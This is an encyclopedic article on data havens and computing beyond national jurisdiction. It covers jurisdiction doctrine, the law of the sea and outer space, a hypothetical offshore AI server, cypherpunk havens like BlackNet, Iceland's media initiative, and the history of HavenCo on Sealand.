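# Data havens and computing beyond national jurisdiction, from Sealand to orbit

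## What it means for a computer to be outside a state's jurisdiction

A data haven is a place, legal system or technical arrangement meant to hold data or run computers beyond the reach of laws that would otherwise apply. People have been proposing and building them since the 1970s. The best known, HavenCo, rented out servers on a wartime gun platform in the North Sea. Others have tried or planned bunkers and ships, and companies have begun to put computers into orbit. Not all of these projects set out to avoid the law, but many of their founders hoped that no state could govern a computer located outside all national territory.

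In the 1990s, many scholars thought of the internet as a separate place where states had no authority. *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty* (2025), by the law professor Vivek Krishnamurthy, traces how that view lost out. The conventional argument against it is that practically all of the internet's machinery, and its billions of users, are on the territory of some state. A data haven addresses only half of that argument, because its builder moves the machinery but not the users.

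AI has made jurisdiction over computers more important. Compute governance regulates AI by tracking, licensing, limiting or inspecting the chips and data centers it needs, so it depends on some state being able to reach either the hardware or the people who run it.

### Three powers in one word

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for several powers, and a computer can be beyond the reach of one but within the reach of another. The standard American division appears in the American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of a handbook for judges. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make its law apply to people, things or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its authority to bring people or things before its courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel compliance, by seizure, arrest or order, and to punish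 those who refuse.

A state's legislature can forbid a gambling site whose owner lives abroad to take bets from the state's residents. Whether the state's courts can hear a case against the owner is a separate question. An American court needs an absent defendant to have "minimum contacts" with the place where it sits. In 2014 the US Supreme Court rejected claims against a multinational over wrongs that a foreign subsidiary had allegedly committed entirely overseas, because the company was not "essentially at home" where it was sued. Even if a court rules against the owner, the state's police cannot go abroad to collect the judgment.

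A state needs some connection to a matter before it can make rules about it, and lawyers accept only a few kinds of connection. The plainest is territory. A state may regulate what happens within its borders and aboard ships, aircraft and spacecraft on its own registers. The closely related effects doctrine lets it regulate conduct abroad that has substantial consequences at home. Under the American Law Institute's Third Restatement of foreign relations law, an intended effect was enough, but the wording of the newer Fourth, which appears in H2O's open casebook page *Territorial Principle*, covers only conduct that actually has a substantial effect.

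A state may regulate its own citizens and companies anywhere on the basis of their nationality. The US Supreme Court held in 1941 that this extends to what Americans do on the high seas. A company's nationality can depend on the law under which it was incorporated, its principal place of business, or both.

Fewer cases depend on the remaining grounds for jurisdiction. Under the protective principle, a state may punish foreigners for acts abroad against its security or basic functions, such as espionage or counterfeiting its money. Under the passive personality principle, a state may claim cases in which the victim was one of its nationals. Any state may prosecute a handful of universal crimes, including piracy, genocide, torture and the slave trade, but running an unlicensed server is not one of them.

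For anyone who offers computing to the public, effects and nationality are the most important grounds for jurisdiction, and they are loose enough that a dozen states could have a fair claim to regulate the same machine. The Third Restatement set out a reasonableness test to limit such claims. The US Supreme Court declined to apply it, and later called the case-by-case balancing "too complex to prove workable".

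Enforcement is much more tightly bound to territory. The classic statement of this principle comes from a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. On 2 August 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt*, which sank, killing eight Turks. The *Lotus* continued to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities asked the officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine.

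France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule entitling it to try a Frenchman for what he did aboard a French ship. The judges disagreed. They held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule permits it, but that it has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its own law, in its own courts, to things that happened elsewhere. The collision had done its harm on a Turkish ship, which they treated as equivalent to Turkish territory.

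Turkey could apply its law to a collision at sea, and it could enforce that law because Demons had sailed into its port. Had the *Lotus* been bound for Marseille, Turkey's law would still have applied, but Turkey would not have had him in custody. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes stated the same condition in 1911, writing that a state may punish someone for harm he causes from outside it "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power".

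States later reversed the *Lotus* result for collisions. Under Article 97 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the flag state (the state that registered the ship) or the accused's own state may now prosecute. Modern writers also state the wider principle more cautiously than the judges did. Krishnamurthy, following a leading textbook, starts from a presumption that jurisdiction is territorial, so a state needs a specific basis to reach further. For a server with customers on land, the two approaches give much the same result, because effects or nationality will usually provide that basis.

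States can make laws that apply abroad more freely than they can enforce them there. Two countries may both forbid the same transaction, and neither has to give way until one of them acts. But a raid or an arrest displaces the local state's authority, and states owe each other a duty not to intervene. The United States therefore may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even where American law validly applied and the court properly heard the case. Its officers may investigate or make arrests on foreign soil only if the host state consents. Lawyers have not settled whether police in one country who log in to a computer in another are enforcing their law abroad.

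### Where a state's territory stops

A state's territory is its land plus a strip of water called the territorial sea. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, this strip can extend up to 12 nautical miles (about 22 km), measured in most places from the low-water line. The state's sovereignty also covers the air above the strip and the seabed below it. Foreign ships have a right to pass through the territorial sea, but a moored data barge could not rely on that right because passage has to be continuous and expeditious.

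The exclusive economic zone extends from there out to 200 nautical miles (370 km). It is not the coastal state's territory, but the state has rights over its natural resources and authority over a few listed subjects, including platforms. Other states keep their freedom to sail through and to lay cables. Under Article 60, only the coastal state may authorize artificial islands and installations for economic purposes, and it has exclusive jurisdiction over them, including for customs, tax and immigration law. The coastal state would therefore regulate a commercial data center on a fixed platform 150 miles out. The builder could not claim the surrounding water, because artificial islands have no territorial sea of their own.

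Article 86, reprinted in i-law's *Ship Registration*, defines the high seas as the sea outside every state's zones. No state may claim sovereignty over any part of them. The freedoms listed in Article 87, as reproduced by the Centre for International Law (2015), include every state's freedom to lay cables there and to build artificial islands and installations that international law permits. A ship on the high seas is, with few exceptions, under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state.

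A state has sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, but no state owns outer space. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, reprinted in the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, bars states from appropriating any part of space. Under the treaty, the state that registers a satellite, called the state of registry, keeps jurisdiction and control over it.

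States have never agreed where airspace ends and outer space begins. When the United Nations subcommittee on space law met in May 2025, one delegation wanted a binding boundary no higher than 110 km above sea level. Others preferred a functional approach, based on what a craft is doing rather than its altitude, and some thought that drawing a line could complicate activities that now run smoothly. The working group on the question took no decision and does not meet again until 2027. The uncertainty affects high-altitude balloons and suborbital flights, but it is little help to an orbiting data haven, because satellites orbit well above 110 km.

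Leaving Antarctica aside, a computer can be outside every state's territory in two places, the high seas and outer space. In both, registration ties the ship or satellite carrying it to some state's law.

### One server and the states that could reach it

A hypothetical floating platform sits in the Atlantic, 300 nautical miles from the nearest coast, with a few hundred AI chips aboard. Panama has registered it as a ship. The operator, meaning the company that runs the facility and can start, stop or change what it does, is Irish. It buys its chips from an American firm. Its technicians are British, and most of its customers are in Germany. A cable runs from the platform to Portugal, and the customers pay into a bank account in Singapore. A real platform might involve different countries, but some country would have to fill nearly every one of these roles.

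| What the server needs | State with a hold on it | Ground for that state's rules | What that state could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform and the chips aboard | Panama | Registration | Board, inspect or seize it at sea |
| New chips and spare parts | United States | Territory; nationality of the seller | Forbid the sale; stop shipments at its ports |
| Operator | Ireland | Nationality | Order the company to act; fine it; seize its Irish assets |
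| Staff | United Kingdom | Nationality | Prosecute them when they come home |
| Customers | Germany | Territory; effects | Punish people in Germany for using the service |
| Network link | Portugal | Territory | Order the carrier to disconnect the cable where it lands |
| Money | Singapore | Territory | Freeze the account |

Only the first row depends on where the platform floats. Distance from shore keeps German or Portuguese police from raiding it, because on the high seas only Panama has the right to board, with narrow exceptions, but it doesn't protect the bank account. The platform can also lose its protection from raids if it enters a port for repairs, since a state may apply its law to foreign vessels there, as Turkey did when it prosecuted Lieutenant Demons.

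States drew up a similar list for pirate radio. Under Article 109 of the United Nations convention, people who make unauthorized broadcasts from the high seas may be tried by the ship's flag state, the state that registered the installation, their own state, any state that can receive the signal, or any state whose authorized radio suffers interference. Any of these states may also arrest them at sea and seize the transmitter. The article covers only radio and television broadcasts intended for the general public, and the convention has no equivalent for servers. Germany could therefore regulate the imagined platform on the basis of its effects, but it would not have the right to board that it might have had against a radio ship.

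A legal claim over a computer also doesn't guarantee control of it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about data centers on land, where the host state, the operator's home state and the users' state may all claim jurisdiction over the same building. Which state prevails depends on its enforcement power, how far the company cooperates and what agreements the states already have. In the paper's sample of 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value. The 48% figure is rough and may be low, since no operator could be identified for projects worth 36% of the total. Through the operators' nationality, the United States can therefore claim jurisdiction over about half of this investment, although all of the data centers are outside its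 territory.

The platform's operator can move its account out of Singapore, hire other technicians or reincorporate in a more permissive state, but such a move usually just replaces one state in the table with another. The operator may not need to escape every state, however. Suppose that only Germany objects to what the server does. Germany can punish its own residents for using it and order German carriers to block it, but to get the machine switched off it needs Ireland, Panama, Portugal or one of the others to act, and they may not want to. German law would apply to the server, but Germany could do little to it directly. The operator is more vulnerable when the objecting state is one it depends on, or one that those states usually cooperate with.

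## The data haven idea, from 1970s privacy reports to Iceland's media laws

The term "data haven" originally described a problem. In *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, the law professor James Grimmelmann (2012) traced it back as far as *National Information Policy*, a 1976 report by a US government committee on privacy. The havens in that report were within the United States, and were either federal agencies exempt from the Freedom of Information Act or private partners. Other agencies could avoid having to disclose records under the Act by moving them to these havens.

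### Records that could leave the country

The term soon took on an international meaning because the first privacy laws applied only within national borders. Sweden had regulated the handling of personal information since 1973, France passed a privacy law at the end of 1977, and West Germany's took effect a few weeks later. A company that disliked such a law could keep its files in another country. Grimmelmann cites a 1977 magazine report that an association of German detective agencies had decided to move its database to Luxembourg.

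In September 1977 about 250 people met in Vienna to discuss the problem at a symposium run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. *The Debate on Trans-Border Data Flows* (1978), an account in the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer, lists their fears. One was that privacy protection, "like water, will tend to the lowest level". Some countries might even write lax laws to attract data storage and processing business.

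The evidence of harm was thin. When a session chairman asked whether anyone had newly detected abuses to report, nobody did. No one knew how much data crossed borders either. The participants did hear of one transfer that a government had stopped. Siemens had wanted to store its worldwide personnel records in West Germany. Swedish trade unions objected because West Germany had no privacy law in force yet, and Sweden's Data Inspection Board refused permission. The country with weaker protection in this case was a large neighbor rather than a tax haven.

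In September 1978, the British management consultant Adrian Norman satirized the idea in "Project Goldfish", a spoof feasibility study for a business that would store data for clients worldwide as discreetly as a Swiss bank. Norman was worried about the companies that such a service would help, and he predicted that small countries would be "willing to provide data havens analogous to tax havens".

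The *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981), from the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental body separate from the European Union, defined data havens as countries with less strict data protection laws, "or none at all". European governments could not enforce their laws inside a haven, but they could stop data from leaving for one. Some required a license to export personal records. Because licenses also hindered legitimate traffic, the Council drafted a treaty. According to the report, the drafters considered a system of reciprocity, in which each country would ban processing on its territory that broke the law of the country where the people in the records lived. They rejected it, partly because people's rights would still have varied from country to country. The convention instead gave its members a "common core" of privacy rules, and data could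 move between them without special controls.

A country with lax privacy rules risked losing business. In January 1982 a member of the British Parliament passed on a warning from a director of the manufacturer Lucas Industries (Hansard, 1982). The director said British industry would be unable to move computer data freely in and out of the country unless Britain urgently adopted the privacy rules that an official committee had recommended in 1978. By the following year a bill was before the House of Lords. A speaker said it was meant to protect individuals and to satisfy the European convention so that British data processors could compete in the European market (Hansard, 1983). The European Union's 1995 data protection directive extended the same pressure to the rest of the world by requiring member states to restrict transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection.

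### From warning to ambition

Novelists picked up the idea in the 1980s, and some credit William Gibson with inventing the term. In his books, a space station in high orbit runs a data haven as a sideline. Bruce Sterling's *Islands in the Net* (1988) stays close to Norman's joke, with Grenada, Singapore and Cyprus storing personal data that companies want but may not lawfully keep. In Neal Stephenson's *Cryptonomicon* (1999), the sultan of a small oil-rich island promises no copyright or other regulation, and the people building the haven are the heroes.

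By then the cypherpunks had been planning real data havens for several years. They were a loose group of libertarian programmers and writers, formed in the early 1990s, who believed that ordinary people could use cryptography to escape state surveillance and censorship. The *Cyphernomicon* (1994), by Timothy May, one of their main theorists, describes data havens as places where data can be "hidden or protected against legal action".

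Grimmelmann finds it ironic that the data haven entered politics as a threat to privacy, in a debate about restricting the flow of information. The cypherpunks later made it a means of protecting speech by encouraging that flow. But the change was mostly in how people judged havens, because May wanted them to hold some of the same files that officials had feared in the 1970s. In one of his examples, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act limits how long credit agencies may keep records, so a lender consults a haven's database and learns that an applicant went bankrupt ten years earlier. The *Cyphernomicon* also defends keeping records of terminal illnesses, so that lenders can turn sick people away.

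### A friendly state or an untraceable network

The cypherpunks' writings describe two kinds of data haven. A state-protected haven is in a known place whose government permits what other governments forbid. A cryptographic haven, which May described as "offshore in cyberspace", has no known location and relies on encryption and anonymity.

May demonstrated a cryptographic data haven in 1993 with BlackNet, an anonymous market for information. *BlackNet* (May, 1998) explains how it worked. Someone with a secret to sell writes an advertisement and attaches a public key, a code with which anyone can encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. The seller sends the advertisement through a chain of remailers, servers that forward mail without revealing where it came from, to a "message pool", such as a public discussion group that computers all over the world copy automatically. A buyer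 encrypts a reply with the seller's key, encloses a key of their own and posts it to the same pool by a similar route. Thousands of people may download the reply, but only the seller can read it. The two can keep trading this way without either learning who or where the other is. In a posting to the cypherpunks' mailing list, May (1995) wrote that such a haven's location "is a public key in cyberspace".

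BlackNet was an educational exercise, and May soon admitted writing it. Even so, one early BlackNet message offered supposed proof that the CIA was blackmailing African diplomats. The cryptographer Dorothy Denning warned that such systems would lead to money laundering, espionage and contract killings. Many cypherpunks thought the gain in freedom outweighed these dangers.

A state-protected haven works only if its host can keep other states out, remains willing to do so, and has courts and officials who leave the operator alone. May doubted that any small host could meet these conditions. In *Libertaria in Cyberspace*, an essay on why networks were safer than islands, he pointed to American embargoes and the invasion of Panama, and wrote that a floating haven would be vulnerable to "a single well-placed torpedo". In January 1998 another member of the mailing list recalled hearing that the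 Seychelles would shield a person from extradition for about $6 million. May replied, "Or until a higher bid comes in", and added that no haven with an identifiable physical location would last long, "at least not serving all types of materials".

The qualification at the end matters because a small state may well be able to shelter something that larger states merely dislike. When the discussion turned to havens on oil rigs and barges, May also raised a commercial objection, replying that even the first one would be a foolish investment.

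Some cypherpunks had already tried the Caribbean island of Anguilla. The American programmer Vince Cate moved there in 1994, founded a hosting company called Offshore Information Services and later gave up his US citizenship. Sean Hastings followed in 1997 and started his own company, IsleByte. At least one firm on the island, PublicData.com.ai, did the kind of business the 1970s reports had predicted, selling Americans' driving-license, voter and other records. One scholar described the trade as illegal in the United States, although the company said it only gave access to public records.

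Anguilla's own laws were a problem because they banned pornography and gambling and let a court shut a company down. Hastings also complained of corruption. The island is a British overseas territory, so it was never outside the reach of a large state. Hastings and another programmer, Ryan Lackey, gave up on Anguilla and founded HavenCo on Sealand.

A cryptographic haven needs no friendly government, but it does need encryption that resists attack, remailers that do not reveal their users, and copies of the data in so many countries that no state can delete them all. Strangers also need a way to pay and trust each other without names. In another message to the list, May (1996) conceded that several pieces of this technology were still missing, and that encryption and authentication were "only the starting points". He also accepted that trade in physical goods, such as human organs, could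 never be as untraceable as trade in information.

BlackNet also had a narrower purpose than a data center, because a message pool can only store and pass on messages. Running a large program still requires a machine with an owner and a power supply, both in some country. Encryption can hide what the machine is doing, but hiding the machine is much harder.

A data haven does not have to be perfect to weaken a law. In *The Internet As A Source Of Regulatory Arbitrage*, the law professor Michael Froomkin described how people with internet access can arrange their communications to fall under whichever country's rules suit them. Governments can make this inconvenient, but some domestic rules still become difficult to enforce.

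### Iceland's lawful haven

In 2010 Iceland's parliament openly took up the state-protected model on behalf of journalists. The country's banks had collapsed in 2008, and many Icelanders thought the press had been too close to power to warn them. In August 2009 one of the banks, Kaupthing, had gagged the public broadcaster's evening news. A group of lawmakers worked with WikiLeaks, the publisher of leaked documents, on the Icelandic Modern Media Initiative. Its chief sponsor, Birgitta Jónsdóttir, said that Iceland would become "the inverse of a tax haven", using its laws to expose secrets instead of hiding them. The plan also had a business case, since Iceland had fast undersea cables, clean power and a climate that keeps servers cool.

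Parliament approved the plan on 16 June 2010 by 50 votes to none. The resolution told the government to prepare legislation but did not itself change any law, although JURIST's *Iceland parliament approves measures to protect press freedoms* (2010) reported that parliament had passed "sweeping media reform laws". According to the initiative's own account, IMMI's *Iceland to become International Transparency Haven*, at least ten existing laws across four ministries needed changing.

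The resolution drew on protections from other countries. Icelandic journalists could already refuse to name a source unless a court ordered them to, but the resolution criticized this exception as much too broad. It proposed letting officials break their duty of secrecy in extreme cases of public interest. As a model for protecting whistleblowers, it cited an American law that pays people who report fraud against the government 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Borrowing from France, it proposed a two-month limit for suing over a publication, with damages capped at €10,000. It also proposed defining more tightly when a court order could make an internet host responsible for its customers' material.

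The proposal that came closest to a data haven concerned foreign libel judgments. Claimants had been suing in England, where the law favored them, over material published elsewhere. One had sued the Icelandic academic Hannes Hólmsteinn Gissurarson there. New York and Florida had passed laws against enforcing such judgments, and the resolution's supporters wanted Iceland to do the same. They also wanted to let an Icelander who lost such a case abroad sue the claimant in Iceland.

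Even a modest measure like whistleblower protection took ten years. Members of parliament had introduced bills on it at least six times by the time one passed, according to the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Iceland Passes First Comprehensive Whistleblower Law* (2020). Parliament approved the act on 12 May 2020, and it came into force on 1 January 2021. It protects public- and private-sector employees who report wrongdoing in good faith. The campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech, in its *Analysis of the Icelandic Act on the protection of whistleblowers*, judged it significantly weaker than the European Union's 2019 directive. The act gives whistleblowers little scope to go public, less than an Icelandic draft from 2013–15 would have.

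Other parts of the package were still stalled a decade after the vote, when the research group Freedom House published *Freedom on the Net 2020* (2020). The report gave Iceland 95 points out of 100 and called it the world's best protector of internet freedom. Iceland was therefore an excellent place to publish by ordinary democratic standards, but it did not offer the strong legal protection that the resolution had described.

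Political support for a haven can also change quickly. By early 2013, less than three years after the unanimous vote, an Icelandic interior minister had proposed a ban on online pornography. Freedom House (2013) reported that the plan stalled, but it showed that a publisher who moves servers to a friendly country also depends on that country's future governments.

### What treaty partners will tolerate

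Iceland had less freedom than New York to ignore an English libel judgment because it belongs to the Lugano Convention, under which European states enforce each other's civil judgments. The convention also bound Britain at the time. The resolution warned that the convention's rules "must be carefully considered".

Protecting sources ran into a similar obstacle. Iceland belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends much of the European Union's law to it, so it had to make telecommunications companies keep records of their customers' connections. Icelandic law set the period at six months. Even if a journalist refused to name a source, police could look for the source in those records. The resolution could do little about this beyond noting that European institutions were about to review the rules.

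Europe's human rights treaty has since moved Iceland toward more liability for speech. In November 2017, according to Freedom House, the European Court of Human Rights found that Icelandic courts had violated a public figure's right to privacy by dismissing his defamation claim against someone who called him a "rapist" on Instagram.

Even the full package would have protected only what was in Iceland. Nieman Lab's *Iceland update* (2010) noted that Icelandic law could shield a publisher's assets and records in Iceland from foreign judgments, but could not fully protect the publisher, even if it had servers there. A newspaper with reporters and a bank account in London could still lose a case there and have to pay. An Icelandic statute also could not have bound the foreign payment companies that cut off donations to WikiLeaks later in 2010.

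Treaties sometimes help a permissive state. Antigua and Barbuda licensed online casinos, and in 2005 the World Trade Organization's appeal body upheld its complaint that the United States was discriminating against them. Iceland could also point to respectable precedents, since nearly every element of its plan came from the law of another democracy. A state bound by treaties can probably be a haven for things its treaty partners disagree about among themselves, as they did about libel. If its partners agree and care a great deal, it has to choose between being a haven and keeping the treaties its economy depends on. Britain faced a much milder version of that choice over data protection in the early 1980s and changed its law.

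Foreign governments had no reason to retaliate against Iceland while its harder proposals were stalled. The delay seems to have had mostly domestic causes, since protecting whistleblowers took ten years even though no treaty prevented it.

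## HavenCo on Sealand, 2000 to 2008

After giving up on Anguilla, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey looked for an even smaller host. They considered islands in the Pacific and building an artificial one on the Cortez Bank, a submerged ridge about 100 miles off San Diego. Through a book called *How to Start Your Own Country*, they found Sealand, a gun platform seven miles off the English coast whose occupant had declared himself a prince. They opened HavenCo there in 2000. Grimmelmann wrote the fullest history of the platform and the company, using unsealed British government files, HavenCo's corporate papers and the founders' accounts of what went wrong.

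### Roughs Tower and the Bates family

During the Second World War, Britain built four antiaircraft forts off the mouth of the Thames. It towed Roughs Tower, the farthest out, into position in February 1942 and sank its base onto a sandbar. About 120 men lived there during the war, inside the two concrete legs that support the fort's 120-by-50-foot deck. The government abandoned the fort in 1948.

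Roy Bates, a former army major, ran a pirate radio station on another of the forts, a mile and a half from the coast. Britain's territorial sea was then three miles wide, so British law covered the station, and in November 1966 a court fined Bates £100 for unlicensed broadcasting. At Christmas he moved to Roughs Tower, which was outside the limit, and threw out two men from a rival station, Radio Caroline. His own guards soon ran out of food and had to leave by lifeboat. Bates took the fort back in April 1967, and his crew then fought off Caroline's boarding parties with petrol bombs.

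Government officials offered Bates £5,000 to leave the tower, but he asked for £90,000. The government's lawyers advised that British criminal law applied to British citizens on the tower, but that a civil suit to recover the tower would probably fail for lack of jurisdiction. On 2 September 1967, while the ministries were still looking for a way to remove him, Bates proclaimed the tower the independent Principality of Sealand.

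A court tested the lawyers' view of the criminal law the next year. On 6 May 1968 Bates's son Michael fired a pistol across the bow of a ship working on a nearby buoy. Prosecutors charged father and son under the Firearms Act, and the judge considered two grounds for trying them. One was the old jurisdiction of the Admiral, which covered British ships anywhere and ships of any flag within three miles of the shore. The prosecution conceded that the tower was not a ship and stood more than three miles out. The other ground was nationality, since Parliament can make law for British subjects anywhere. It had done so for murder and treason, but the judge concluded it had meant the Firearms Act to apply only within British territory. The court acquitted both men in October.

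The judge held only that Parliament had not extended this particular offense to the tower, and he had no doubt that it could, though Sealand's supporters sometimes cite the acquittal as proof of independence. Government lawyers drafted a bill to fill the gap, but in November officials decided that Bates was doing no actual harm and that nothing justified force or special legislation, so the bill went no further.

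Ten years later, in August 1978, a group led by a German lawyer, Gernot Pütz, landed on Sealand by helicopter while Bates was abroad and locked Michael up. Bates retook the platform five days later and held Pütz for about six weeks. West Germany sent a diplomat to check on the prisoner and protested to London. Britain was reluctant to intervene and replied that the imprisonment was taking place "outside British jurisdiction", which gave Sealand its best argument for independence. The German embassy eventually concluded that the affair had been a publicity stunt.

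On 1 October 1987 Britain extended its territorial sea from three miles to twelve. It has maintained ever since that Sealand, seven miles offshore, is within its jurisdiction, but it has never forced a confrontation. When Sealanders fired rifle shots to warn off a British naval auxiliary vessel in 1990, the police investigated, but Grimmelmann could find no clear report of the outcome. Government departments could not agree on which of them was responsible for the tower. In 1997 the Treasury described it as "a portable chattel which happens to be resting on the seabed".

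### Whether Sealand was a state

The Bates family argued that Sealand had already been a state for twenty years when Britain extended its territorial sea in 1987, so the extension could not absorb it. That argument works only if Sealand met the criteria for statehood before 1987. Lawyers have no agreed definition of a state, but the best-known criteria are in the Montevideo Convention of 1933, which requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states.

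The Administrative Court of Cologne applied most of this list in May 1978 and found that Sealand was not a state. It therefore ruled against Alexander Achenbach, who had tried to give up his German citizenship on the ground that he was now a citizen of Sealand. Achenbach, a former diamond dealer, held several of Sealand's offices and was behind that summer's invasion.

The court held that a man-made platform is not territory because it is not a segment of the earth's surface, although it accepted that land reclaimed with dykes can be. Grimmelmann thinks the distinction is strained, since Sealand has clear boundaries and people have lived on it for decades. But there is a practical reason for the law of the sea not to treat platforms as land. Otherwise, a state could build one at the edge of its waters, measure a new limit from there, and repeat this indefinitely.

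Sealand's case was much weaker on population. The court accepted that the principality had 106 citizens and 30 to 40 permanent residents, though the real number aboard has almost always been four or fewer. Even on those figures, it found no people in the legal sense, because the citizens lived their lives elsewhere and shared no "common destiny". Achenbach had submitted an opinion from a law professor, Walter Leisner, who argued that international law sets no minimum number of citizens. Grimmelmann objected in *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that on this view one person could be both the population and the government, which effectively removes both criteria from the test.

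The court also expected a government to look after its people from birth to death, with education and support for those who need it, and said that running casinos was not enough. Other authorities require only that a government have effective control of its territory, which Bates could fairly claim, especially after he expelled the invaders. But some lawyers add that a government must be able to stop people from using its territory against the interests of other states, and a data haven's customers might be doing that.

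Many scholars regard the last item on the list, capacity for relations, as a consequence of statehood rather than a condition for it. They look instead at whether other states recognize the would-be state, and none has recognized Sealand. A United Nations spokesman said in 1982 that the organization was made up of "governments, not gun platforms". Sealand's supporters argue that some states recognized it by their conduct, as when the German diplomat visited in 1978 or when border officials stamped Sealand passports. Grimmelmann calls this "gotcha" recognition because it would hold governments to gestures that they say were not meant as recognition.

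With so few residents and no recognition, Sealand had little chance of persuading a court that it was a state. Britain already regarded the waters around it as British when HavenCo opened there, and the British tax authority said so publicly in June 2000, the month of the launch. Sealand's own chief of security counted on British protection, telling an American radio reporter in 2001 that Britain would never let a foreign power take over the platform.

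### What HavenCo planned and what it built

HavenCo was to announce its opening on 5 June 2000, according to *A Data Sanctuary is Born* (McCullagh, 2000). The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that the company had raised between $1 million and $2 million. HavenCo offered colocation, renting customers space, power and a network connection for their servers. Its founders expected the typical customer to be a company that wanted to keep data beyond the reach of subpoenas (legal demands for evidence). HavenCo would refuse spam, hacking, child pornography and drug-money laundering, but very little else. Lackey said its customers did not want to break the law but wanted "a different set of laws they can comply with".

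HavenCo's business plan called for links to several countries and a backup satellite connection in case Britain cut the network cable. If attackers got past the guards, the staff would switch off the servers and, if necessary, destroy them. In July 2000 Lackey told readers of the technology site Slashdot that the company's security came mainly from cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware, not from the fort. HavenCo hoped eventually to keep customers' data encrypted even while its machines were processing it, so that its own staff could not see what customers were doing. Its founders, who came from the cypherpunk movement, regarded Sealand as a temporary home until strong encryption was in general use, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V* (2011).

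HavenCo's worst-case plan was to accept British law and continue as an ordinary British hosting company. The founders had incorporated it in Anguilla, a British territory, and later in Cyprus. They also registered it to do business in England. Britain therefore had some claim over the company as well as the platform.

Grimmelmann's study makes it possible to compare the launch promises with what HavenCo really had:

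| | Planned | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Up to $65 million by the end of the third year | Enough to cover cash costs, but not the company's debts |
| Customers | Companies wanting subpoena-proof storage | About ten, mostly gambling sites |
| Server rooms | One leg of the fort full of servers, in nitrogen that staff could enter only with scuba gear | No nitrogen, and a leg that was never full of servers |
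| Network | Very fast links to several countries, with satellite as a backup | For long periods, a satellite link of 128 kilobits per second |
| People | 19 employees after a year, with four guards always on duty | Usually one or two employees aboard |
| Price | High enough to make even ordinary colocation profitable | About ten times the price of comparable space on land |

HavenCo had to rely on a satellite link because its fiber-optic cable to England was delayed. All its customers shared the link, which was about as fast as a good home connection at the time. Attackers could knock the servers offline for days by flooding the link with traffic. The company that provided service over the cable later went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which caused a two-month outage. Diesel generators supplied the power, and all equipment had to arrive by boat. The cheapest hosting plan cost $750 a month.

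HavenCo was also badly run. Hastings left within months of the launch. The staff spent so much time on journalists that they lost track of inquiries from potential customers. The company never issued shares to its investors. It didn't let visitors go down into the server rooms and said this was for security, but it actually kept them out because there was nothing to see there.

Lackey (2003) disclosed most of this in *HavenCo*, a talk at the Defcon hackers' conference. By then he had left the company on bad terms and claimed that it owed him $220,000, so he had a motive to blame others. But much of what he disclosed was also embarrassing to him, because he had been HavenCo's chief technical officer and had helped create the myth. The year before, HavenCo had told a reporter that it had been profitable since 2001. Lackey said in his talk that this was true only if one ignored debts that would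 come due later.

### The film dispute and the takeover

The largest of those debts was to Sealand. In 2000, expecting large profits within a few years, HavenCo had agreed to make a series of large cash payments to the Bates family. Michael Bates, who had taken over Sealand's affairs from his father in 1999 and was nominally HavenCo's chief executive, tolerated missed payments until the fall of 2001. Then an adviser to the family became involved. By Lackey's account, the adviser interfered with technical decisions and wanted customer inquiries to go to his girlfriend in Britain. He also worried that HavenCo was damaging Sealand's campaign for recognition. Lackey began adding customers and services, including an anonymous remailer, without telling the family what they were.

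In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur, Alex Tan, proposed streaming films from Sealand. The film industry had quickly shut down his previous site, which offered films without permission. This time he planned to buy the DVDs and let only one customer at a time watch each film. An American court had already found that a similar service for music clearly infringed copyright. But Sealand had signed no copyright treaty, and Lackey later said the plan might have been legal there "because we could have written" the law.

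The family turned Tan down because they feared that the United States would press Britain, which would then press Sealand. Lackey complained that HavenCo faced more restrictions than an American internet provider, and decided to leave gradually. In November 2002 he and the family agreed that Sealand would run the company, issue the missing shares and start paying its debts, while he would stay on as a reseller. He handed over administrative access to the servers. Within days, he said, the family broke the agreement, shut him out and seized personal computers he had left aboard. He described HavenCo as "effectively 'nationalized'". Sealand's representative said only that he was no longer an employee and had no valid visa to return.

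Michael Bates disputed this account in a 2011 email to the journalist Nate Anderson. He said he had also put a great deal of time and effort into HavenCo and had received almost nothing for it. He added that he had lost trust in Lackey as Lackey grew more secretive, and that the family wanted Sealand to be a responsible member of the world community. The two accounts partly overlap. Lackey admitted that he had hidden services from the family, and the company had not made the payments it had promised. Bates and Lackey disagree about whether the family broke the 2002 agreement, and no court ever examined that question.

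The family tried to keep the business going, but almost all the technical knowledge had left with Lackey, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part II* (2011). In June 2006 a fire caused about £500,000 of damage to the platform, and a British military helicopter flew the only guard to a hospital. By 2007 HavenCo's terms of service prohibited copyright infringement, libel and any pornography that would be illegal in the European Union. The website went offline in 2008, and the company's internet address then led to a server outside Sealand's network.

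The family tried again five years later. In *The World's Most Notorious Micronation Has the Secret to Protecting Your Data*, Stackpole (2013) reported that Avi Freedman, one of the original investors, had received an unexpected email from a Sealand prince. In the summary of a later talk, *Datahavens from HavenCo to Today*, Lackey conceded that such projects had "largely failed" so far but was still optimistic about them.

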